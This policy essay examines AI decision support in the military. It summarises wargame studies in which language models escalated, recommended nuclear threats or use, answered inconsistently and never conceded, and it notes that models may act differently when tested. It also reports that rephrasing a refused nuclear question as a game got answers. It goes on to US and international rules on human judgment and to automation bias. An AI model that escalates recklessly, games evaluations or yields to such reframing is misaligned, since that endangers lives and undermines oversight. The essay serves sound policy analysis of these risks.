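### Sorting four tasks

| | Counting vehicles | Forecasting ammunition needs | Ranking targets | Judging whether an exercise hides an attack |
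|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant data | Plentiful for common types | Firing and supply records, some unreliable | Past lists, which reflect past priorities | A handful of cases |
| Checkable answer | Yes, by recounting | Yes, within days | Only in part | Often only when it is too late |
| Stable conditions | Fairly, until terrain or camouflage changes | Until the fighting changes | No, because aims change | No |
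| Room for manipulation | Decoys and camouflage | Some, through feints | Decoys and planted reports | Very large |
| Time to correct | Usually | Hours or days | Days, or only minutes | Possibly hours |
| Reversible harm | Depends on the use | Mostly | No, after a strike | Probably not |

Questions about vehicle counts come closest to the ideal narrow question, but the wording matters. Software is well suited to answering "How many tank-shaped objects are in this field?" Answering "How many tanks does the brigade have?" also requires knowing how many of those objects are inflatable decoys and how many real tanks are hidden under trees. A staff could have software answer the first question and an analyst answer the second, using the software's count and other reports.

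Miscounting enemy vehicles by five hardly matters if a planner is estimating the enemy's fuel consumption. But if each counted vehicle becomes a target, mistaking a tractor for an enemy vehicle may kill the farmer driving it.

Much of ammunition forecasting is bookkeeping. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a process in which units project their needs up to 72 hours ahead, starting from the tempo of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. Suppose an artillery unit has 60 planned targets and needs eight shells for each, or 480 in all. Software can calculate that total and update it whenever the plan changes. But the unit will also fire at unplanned targets. If past records show that these add between 40% and 120%, the unit needs between 672 and 1,056 shells, and the right figure depends largely on whether the enemy attacks.

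So even this narrow task involves a question about intent. The software can show the range and the factors behind it, and the commander can decide which enemy to prepare for. A late mistake can usually be fixed by turning a lorry round, but a unit that runs out of shells during an assault cannot wait for the lorry.

Ranking targets involves several kinds of question. Software can list which targets are within range, how recently someone saw each one, and which available weapons could damage it. Yet even the question about weapons depends on the commander's purpose. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the right weapon for a building depends on whether the aim is to make it unusable temporarily or permanently, or to destroy what is inside.

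Putting the targets in order requires someone to say what matters. Suppose a tool scores each target out of ten for importance and for certainty of identification. A bridge gets 9 and 5, and a radar gets 6 and 9. If importance counts for 70% of the total, the bridge leads by 7.8 to 6.9. If the two count equally, the radar leads by 7.5 to 7.0. Nobody can check which ranking is correct, because the answer depends on the weights, and the weights express what the commander wants and what risks to civilians are acceptable. If an engineer at the contractor chose them, that engineer has made part of the commander's decision. The staff should therefore let software fill in the facts, have the commander set the weights, and show how the order changes when they change. (Law and policy may reserve some of these choices to people in any case.)

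Judging whether an exercise hides an attack does poorly on nearly every question. Suppose a neighbour has held four large exercises a year for 30 years, and one of the 120 was cover for an attack. A model that correctly flags that one has a perfect detection record, but a single success shows with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is above 5%. Five successes out of five would show only that the rate is above about 55%, and a country that had suffered five such attacks would probably already be suspicious of exercises without a model.

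Even a model that performed well would raise mostly false alarms. If it detected 90% of hidden attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent exercises, it would raise about 13 alarms in the 30 years, at most one of them correct. A government that mobilised each time would needlessly alarm its neighbour about 12 times, and one that learned to ignore the alarms might ignore the correct one. The opponent also has every reason to study what the model classifies as normal.

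### Language models in simulated crises

Some officers may still want to ask a language model about a rival's intentions, since it will always produce a fluent answer. Researchers have put models into simulated crises to see what kind of advice they produce.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with one model controlling all eight in each game. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran ten games for each combination. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

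None of the models showed significant de-escalation over the 14 days. When the game opened without an attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score still rose from 10.15 to 26.02, but GPT-4 took no violent action. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version without the safety training that commercial models receive. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. No people played this game, so the results can't be used to judge whether the models escalated more than officials would have.

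*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised a US president during a fictional crisis with Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game, with 80 runs for each set-up. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These results do not establish that the models and experts agreed on those actions, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

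All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon handle targeting. Two other results are more worrying for anyone seeking advice from a model. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether their members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and their discussions kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A staff that asks a model to simulate a debate may therefore get the same opinion from every participant.

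These models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Each side then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a side's action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew about the accident.

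Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. The table gives the number of appearances in which it reached each level of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini had deliberately chosen all-out war by the fourth turn.

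Deadlines seemed to affect escalation a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a staff that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it unusually restrained.

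No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions. An adviser that never suggests a concession could distort a decision by omitting that option, even if it recommends nothing reckless.

Payne's games also provide evidence on how well models read an opponent's intent. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out war is 1,000, which is fairly good. But the models failed at some of the moments that decided games. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead ordered nuclear strikes. Its past restraint had been a good guide to its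 actions until it was about to lose. A low average error mostly reflects the turns on which little changed.

### Asking the same question twice

An officer is more likely to ask a model a single question than to let it run a country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that single-question use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country receiving the advice and, in crisis scenarios, sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses.

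In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of responses, but they recommended either threatening or using them in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses. All five answers matched on only 43% of crisis prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on a certain question. If three officers each ask it once, separately, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation, and that officer could not tell that it was unusual. Repeating the question would reveal the disagreement but would not show which answer was wise. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in crises, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

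The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be sensible.

A change that comes from language alone is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a contest between two fictional countries and asked for one decision in the tenth round, varying only the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allies who consult the same model in their own languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

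Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such findings have caused too much alarm. They rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' game around a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76, a 57% reduction, and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

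The experiment used one model, with ten games per setting, but it shows that some alarming results depend on careless set-up. A sentence that reduces escalation is an improvement only if restraint is the right response, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure how well the countries achieved their other goals. If fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation score, the officer who writes the prompt can considerably influence the recommendation, perhaps without realising it.

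### From simulated play to real advice

Games differ from headquarters in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Payne's models played leaders trying to win territory, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. The Japanese-language experiment used a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. An officer who asked directly might also get a refusal, or might learn to phrase the question as a game.

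Fixed menus also leave out much of what real advisers do, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or attaching conditions. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis responses and 28 of 72 others. Most of these answers were close to a listed option with conditions attached, so the original menu had partly captured the models' answers but removed the qualifications that an experienced adviser might care about most.

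The studies also have no correct answers against which to score the models. A high rate of nuclear threats is disturbing, but nobody can prove that a particular threat was wrong in an invented crisis. The experiments don't show what a commander would do with the advice. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

Inconsistency is the finding most likely to matter outside the game. If a model's answer changes when someone repeats or translates the question, at least some of its answers reflect something other than the crisis. That is reason enough not to base a judgment of intent on a model alone. Consistent, moderate answers would be much weaker evidence in the model's favour, because they might depend on the absence of a deadline or on one sentence in the prompt. A military that still wants such advice should test its own set-up,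 with its own documents and prompts, and give its officers the same scenarios for comparison.

### When software filters what people see

AI can still influence the answer to a question reserved for people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that software that only analyses intelligence or ranks options already shapes decisions about lethal force. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise counts analyses, recommendations and predictions among the outputs that inform a human decision.

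Suppose an analyst has to judge whether an exercise is cover for an attack, and software picks out 200 of 10,000 messages for the analyst to read. Of the 10,000 messages, 40 point towards an attack, such as an order for blood supplies, and 40 point towards an ordinary exercise, such as train bookings for the journey home. Engineers trained the software to find warning signs, so it passes on 32 of the alarming messages and only 8 of the reassuring ones. The evidence was evenly balanced, but the analyst sees four alarming messages for every reassuring one. The software therefore strongly influences the judgement about intent, even though it was used only to select messages.

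This is a serious objection to any neat division of labour, even though staff officers have always filtered reports before commanders see them. A commander can ask officers what they left out and why, and intelligence and supply officers tend to leave out different things, whereas sections that all use the same filter lose the same messages.

A better reply is to treat filtering as a separate task and ask the same six questions about it. Filtering does well on some of them because people can check what a filter discards. If staff read a random 200 of the 9,800 discarded messages each day, they will find less than one relevant message a day on average. Over 30 similar days, they should find about 20 reassuring messages and 5 alarming ones, which would reveal the filter's slant. This check is useful in peacetime but far too slow for a crisis that lasts only two or three days.

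For the few questions that a headquarters reserves for people, it can also have a separate team read every message. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 messages take about 56 hours to read, or one eight-hour shift for seven analysts. A headquarters can spare that many analysts for one question about war and peace, but not for every question its staff has. For the other questions, software could rank the messages without removing any, although tired people rarely read to the end of a list.

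Given this objection, a staff should trace each output to the decision it will affect and apply the stricter standard if that decision depends on intent. The same filter may still be acceptable for finding reports of blocked roads.

### The poor record of human judgment

There is also a case for giving AI more of these questions. Before Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in October 1973, it presented its build-up as an exercise, and Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely almost to the end. Payne draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed how leaders' biases distort their reading of adversaries and can make hostility spiral from harmless beginnings. If people are this bad at reading intent, reserving the job for them seems to reflect habit more than caution.

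The history is a good reason to distrust confident analysts but a weaker reason to replace them with software, because nobody has shown that software does better than even their poor record. The shortage of past cases makes it hard for people to learn, and also hard to train or test a model. Payne's models made a very human mistake when they treated an opponent's past restraint as a promise of future restraint.

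Human errors also differ from one person to the next, which is sometimes a strength. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some of its troops gathered in Belarus for an announced exercise. US officials warned publicly of an attack, while several European governments doubted it. If they had all relied on one AI model, they would probably have been right or wrong together.

AI can still help with such a judgment without making it. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a programme at the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that aims to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. A tool like this might flag three reports that an assessment leaves out, and the analyst can look them up. Staff can also break a question of intent into narrower ones, such as whether the neighbour has moved blood supplies forward, cancelled leave or booked trains home. Software can often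 find evidence on these points that people can check. An opponent can fake some of the signs, so a person still has to judge what they mean together.

A military that wants to know whether models could do more can have them forecast alongside its analysts, without showing anyone the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Each question would need a date and a clear outcome, as in "Will the visiting brigades have left the border by the end of the month?" Brier scores would show whether the models or the analysts forecast better. With 200 exercises a year around the world, a useful record would build up fairly quickly, although nearly all of it would come from exercises that ended peacefully.

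## Rules that reserve decisions to people

A commander deciding which questions to give to software must also follow rules set by higher authorities. An act of Congress binds the whole US Department of Defense, and a department directive binds its staff until the department changes it. International declarations depend on governments keeping their word. The most binding rules also tend to be the narrowest. The most detailed rule in force covers weapons, while the texts that cover AI decision support systems are mostly promises.

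### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad.

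The directive attaches fairly concrete requirements to the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. For example, if a drone sent to destroy radars in one valley before noon has found none by then, it may not go on to the next valley on its own. A weapon's controls must also show trained operators its status and how to switch its functions on and off.

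None of this requires a person to approve each shot, though even specialists have thought otherwise. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that department policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a defence official still described the directive as keeping a human in the loop.

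*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a better reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which people must take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon may have met this requirement, even if it then operates by itself.

The department left the phrase open because a single rule had to cover very different weapons. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, setting and function. If a ship's radar first detects incoming missiles 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 80 seconds to respond, or about eight seconds per missile if there are ten. The captain therefore has to exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic defences and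 where they may fire. A planner choosing a building to bomb tomorrow has hours, and could not justify deciding in eight seconds.

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomes the reference to human judgment but objects that neither version of the directive specifies what level is appropriate or who decides. It also notes that the revision replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds more like a prediction than an order. An official attributed the change to the department's style guide. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, who directed the department's office for policy on emerging capabilities, calling the revision "not a major policy change". He added that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

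### Why most decision software falls outside it

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It mentions tasks that decision aids perform, such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them, but only as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon.

Suppose an army buys a program that ranks enemy radars by threat. The directive applies if engineers build the program into a missile battery's controls, because it is then part of a weapon. It probably doesn't apply if a planning officer runs the program on a computer 300 kilometres away, even if the officer's list goes straight to the same battery. The program has the same influence on the strike in both cases. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise this gap in the directive.

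In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed to close this gap. Its draft of the annual defence bill would make the department write or revise rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. That includes software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and pointed to the department's heavy use of such software to plan strikes on Iran. He worries that people can hardly follow how AI reached its answer, whereas the many specialists in a conventional planning group check one another.

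Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, also favours oversight. He expects the difficulty will be loosening the restrictions promptly as the software improves.

Which software the rules cover would depend largely on how officials interpret "materially influence". A message filter can sway an analyst's judgment about war, but its buyer could honestly describe it as a search tool. Without examples like this, the rules would not cover the least visible software.

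The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, covers AI that can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action", but only if the system is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The quoted language seems to fit decision aids, yet a program on a planning officer's computer could still fall outside the bill.

One existing law, the defence act for fiscal year 2026, covers more than weapons. It created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the department, and the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must include a strategy with safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making", so the word "appropriate", already used for weapons, now applies to decisions in general. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, no public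 document showed whether the committee had met.

### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The White House also ordered a yearly review because AI is changing so quickly. The memorandum stresses the chain of command and the responsibility of commanders. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only in an accusation that competitors neglect it. It therefore contains no instruction to keep or drop the old standard.

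A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid rewrite would pose to US troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would offset any change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

Tan (2026) favoured a more modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Some weapons that can act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons, and only policy keeps them in that class. This is possible because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. A new policy could therefore reclassify such a weapon as autonomous without any change to its hardware.

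The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and there appears to be no public report since then that the department has issued it. The 2023 text is the latest version known to be public, so it is not known what the update changed, if anything. The department may have met its deadline without announcing it, because an earlier defence act requires it to brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but not to tell the public. The June memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

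The memorandum separately ordered a policy on governing AI in all national security systems, again within 90 days. That policy could matter more for decision support than the directive does, because it need not be limited to weapons.

### The Senate committee's framework

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the defence bill, which would put much more into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the text to a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds conditions that a system could plainly fail:

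- Human operators can supervise the system.
- They can intervene or stop it, and a fail-safe mechanism lets them take manual control.
- The people controlling it receive enough data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection.

A useful record for the launcher aid would contain the image, the software version, the confidence score and the name of the analyst who confirmed the flag. After a mistaken strike, investigators could tell whether the software had mislabelled a lorry or a planner had overruled the analyst.

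Recording the "logic" is harder because a learned model has no readable rules. The record might therefore contain only the input, the output and an explanation that other software generated afterwards. Investigators could easily give that explanation too much weight.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable entries because there are more of them. If one in 50 bad recommendations leads to a wrongful strike, the department could learn from the 49 that did no harm. But officers will report few near misses if they expect blame. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also included a section on AI incident reporting, so the two chambers were close on this point.

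Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban is less firm than it looks because it depends on the phrase that Human Rights Watch found unclear. A contractor could argue for years about whether a system violates it. The requirement for a way to stop the system is much less open to dispute.

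Two other parts of the draft affect whether the conditions would work in practice. One makes the department's operational test office responsible for ensuring that covered systems function as expected against an adversary who adapts. Liang points out that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The other orders a study of how AI affects essential military skills, which matters because switching to manual control helps little if the crew has forgotten how to work manually.

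### The December defence bill

The House draft names planning and targeting software but leaves most of the rules to the department, which would have a year to update its policy. The new policy would have to include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. The Senate draft would write many more of the rules into law.

Basumallik and colleagues warn that such detailed rules may prove too rigid or go out of date. They suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review it. An expiry date would address Bender's worry about controls that stay too tight, but it would also let the protections lapse if Congress were too busy or divided to renew them.

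In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards in the bill. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of annual reports, regional test hubs, and a trial of automated data security for AI systems. These sections may improve testing, but none of them reserves a decision to a person.

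It remains unclear how much the compromise keeps of the Senate committee's framework, including the conditions on supervision, intervention and records, the incident repository, and a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. At that date the bill was not yet law, so the framework was still a proposal that one committee had approved.

### Nuclear launch and the steps before it

The Senate draft would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban resembles an understanding that President Biden and President Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding consists of a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no definitions or inspections. It required little of either government, since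 neither was known to want software to make that decision, but it gave them a shared statement to build on.

A president deciding how to respond to a possible missile attack relies on work done in the minutes before. Satellites and radars detect a possible launch, software sorts the signals, officers judge whether the attack is real, and planners present options with targets. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which may leave the president ten minutes or less to decide. If a rule reserves only the final choice to the president, AI can still shape every earlier step.

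A ban on AI launch decisions would still allow software to assess warnings of an attack. In the false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in the warning centre, judged the warning to be false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch anything, so the ban would have allowed software to do his job.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. The word "informing" covers warning and advice, though governments can disagree about which steps are critical.

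| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledges, 2022 | Covered | Covered where critical | National policy |
| US guidance on AI in national security, October 2024 | Covered | Covered where critical | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Statement by two leaders |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Covered | No ban on AI in targeting | Proposed law |

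Guidance accompanying the AI memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 barred agencies from removing a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 cancelled Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" without publicly replacing that ban, though the classified annex may contain a replacement. The 2022 pledge is a separate policy, but a president can change it without a vote in Congress.

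The Senate committee also left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Her bill suggests that senators did not take "for any decision" to include advice that a president relies on, though the phrase could be read that broadly.

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI in the warning system. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could help process data for nuclear decisions but should never make the decisions. If software sorts sensor data two minutes faster, the president may have 12 minutes to decide instead of ten, and an officer like Petrov may have more time to question an alarm.

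The design of the system matters as much as the presence of a person. US practice is to seek confirmation of a warning from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If a single AI model merges both feeds into one score before any officer sees them, the officer is still in the loop but can no longer check one sensor against the other. A rule for warning systems could require that officers always see the two feeds separately, which testers could verify by looking at the screen.

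### Declarations between states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration has no legal force. According to the State Department, it covers military AI used in decision support systems as well as in weapons.

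Several of the declaration's measures fit those systems well. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. The declaration does not specify how well people must understand the systems or how to test this, and it does not create a body to hear complaints.

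The February version called for states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The November version dropped this provision. The change is an example of how these texts tend to attract more signatures as their commitments are reduced.

In a 2021 position paper on military uses of AI, China asked states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control. But in UN talks it has described autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon that nobody can switch off, so a ban on weapons with all these features would rule out very little. It also would not cover software that only gives advice.

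The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have sought agreement among more states. At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. At Seoul in 2024, 61 states backed a longer blueprint that restored the broad nuclear wording, but China did not. In guidance published in September 2025, a commission that grew out of the first summit urged governments to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed a set of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

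The UN General Assembly has drawn wider attention to the subject but has not set binding rules. After a resolution in December 2024, the Secretary-General collected states' views on military AI in a 2025 report, and the Assembly then called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. A separate resolution in late 2025 addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. It passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia, the states whose conduct matters most, voted against it.

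The draft text from other UN talks, on autonomous weapons, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American directive, it does not specify how much is required. States that disagree about most other issues seem to find this wording the easiest to accept.

### Can anyone check whether a state complies?

Even the directive, the firmest rule in force, is hard for outsiders to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had gone through the directive's senior review or would do so. The public can't tell whether the standard has ever stopped or changed a weapon. Congress has since required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but these mainly help its own committees.

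Checking a rival's compliance is even harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, and satellites can monitor them afterwards. But a control panel with a confirmation step for each target looks the same whether or not the software can proceed without an officer's confirmation, and a government could remove that step in an update after the inspection. Each side also has reason to suspect the other of doing so in a war, when a few seconds may seem decisive.

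The best argument for the word "appropriate" is that fixed rules, though easier to check, would sometimes lead to worse outcomes. If a treaty required two minutes of human review for every target, a ship's crew with 80 seconds to respond could not defend itself without breaking the treaty. A planner bombing a building next to a school could comply by looking at the screen for two minutes without learning that the school was there.

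Different settings may call for different standards, but a military can still write each one down. The concept of employment for a targeting tool could require a named officer with the power to reject targets to look at the original image of each proposed target and spend at least ten minutes on the review. The officer could then review at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. If the records show 200 approvals for that shift, an auditor knows that the officer broke the rule, without having to guess what the officer was thinking.

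## Whether people still exercise judgment when AI advises them

An auditor can confirm from the records that an officer spent ten minutes on each proposed target, but not whether the officer looked at anything besides the software's summary or felt free to reject it.

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In the same post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he wrote that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both statements can be true, but once software does its part in seconds, human review becomes the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry will want to shorten it.

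### What a decision needs besides a signature

Suppose software labels a building as an ammunition store and recommends bombing it. To make a real decision, an officer needs time to examine the case and some information that didn't come through the software, such as a recent photograph. The officer also needs the competence to notice what doesn't fit, such as a bus stop outside the supposed ammunition store, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the others help much less. For example, an officer who has an hour but only the software's summary will learn nothing new by rereading it.

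Automation bias mainly deprives people of independent information, because they stop looking for it. They may miss something the software didn't flag (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch for events in a simple flight simulator, some with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

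A heavy workload leaves officers less time to review each target, and it also weakens their authority in practice. Approving a target may take one click, while rejecting it takes a written reason and perhaps an argument with whoever nominated it. An officer with 40 more targets waiting will be tempted to approve a doubtful one, despite having the formal right to reject it.

The way an AI system presents its advice affects how well people use their own competence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators may defer too much to language models because the models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. A label reading "ammunition store, 94%" also suggests an answer before the analyst has looked at the building.

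Expertise only partly protects people from following bad AI advice. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. This was ordinary work for them, done without the stress of combat. When the suggestion was right, every experience group graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

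The presence of a person is weak evidence that anyone is exercising judgment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not reflect how systems behave in practice. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

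People can also fail by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Training officers only to doubt their software would make such mistakes more likely.

### Experiments on who defers to AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the best-known study of automation bias in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The study measured how often they did.

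People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

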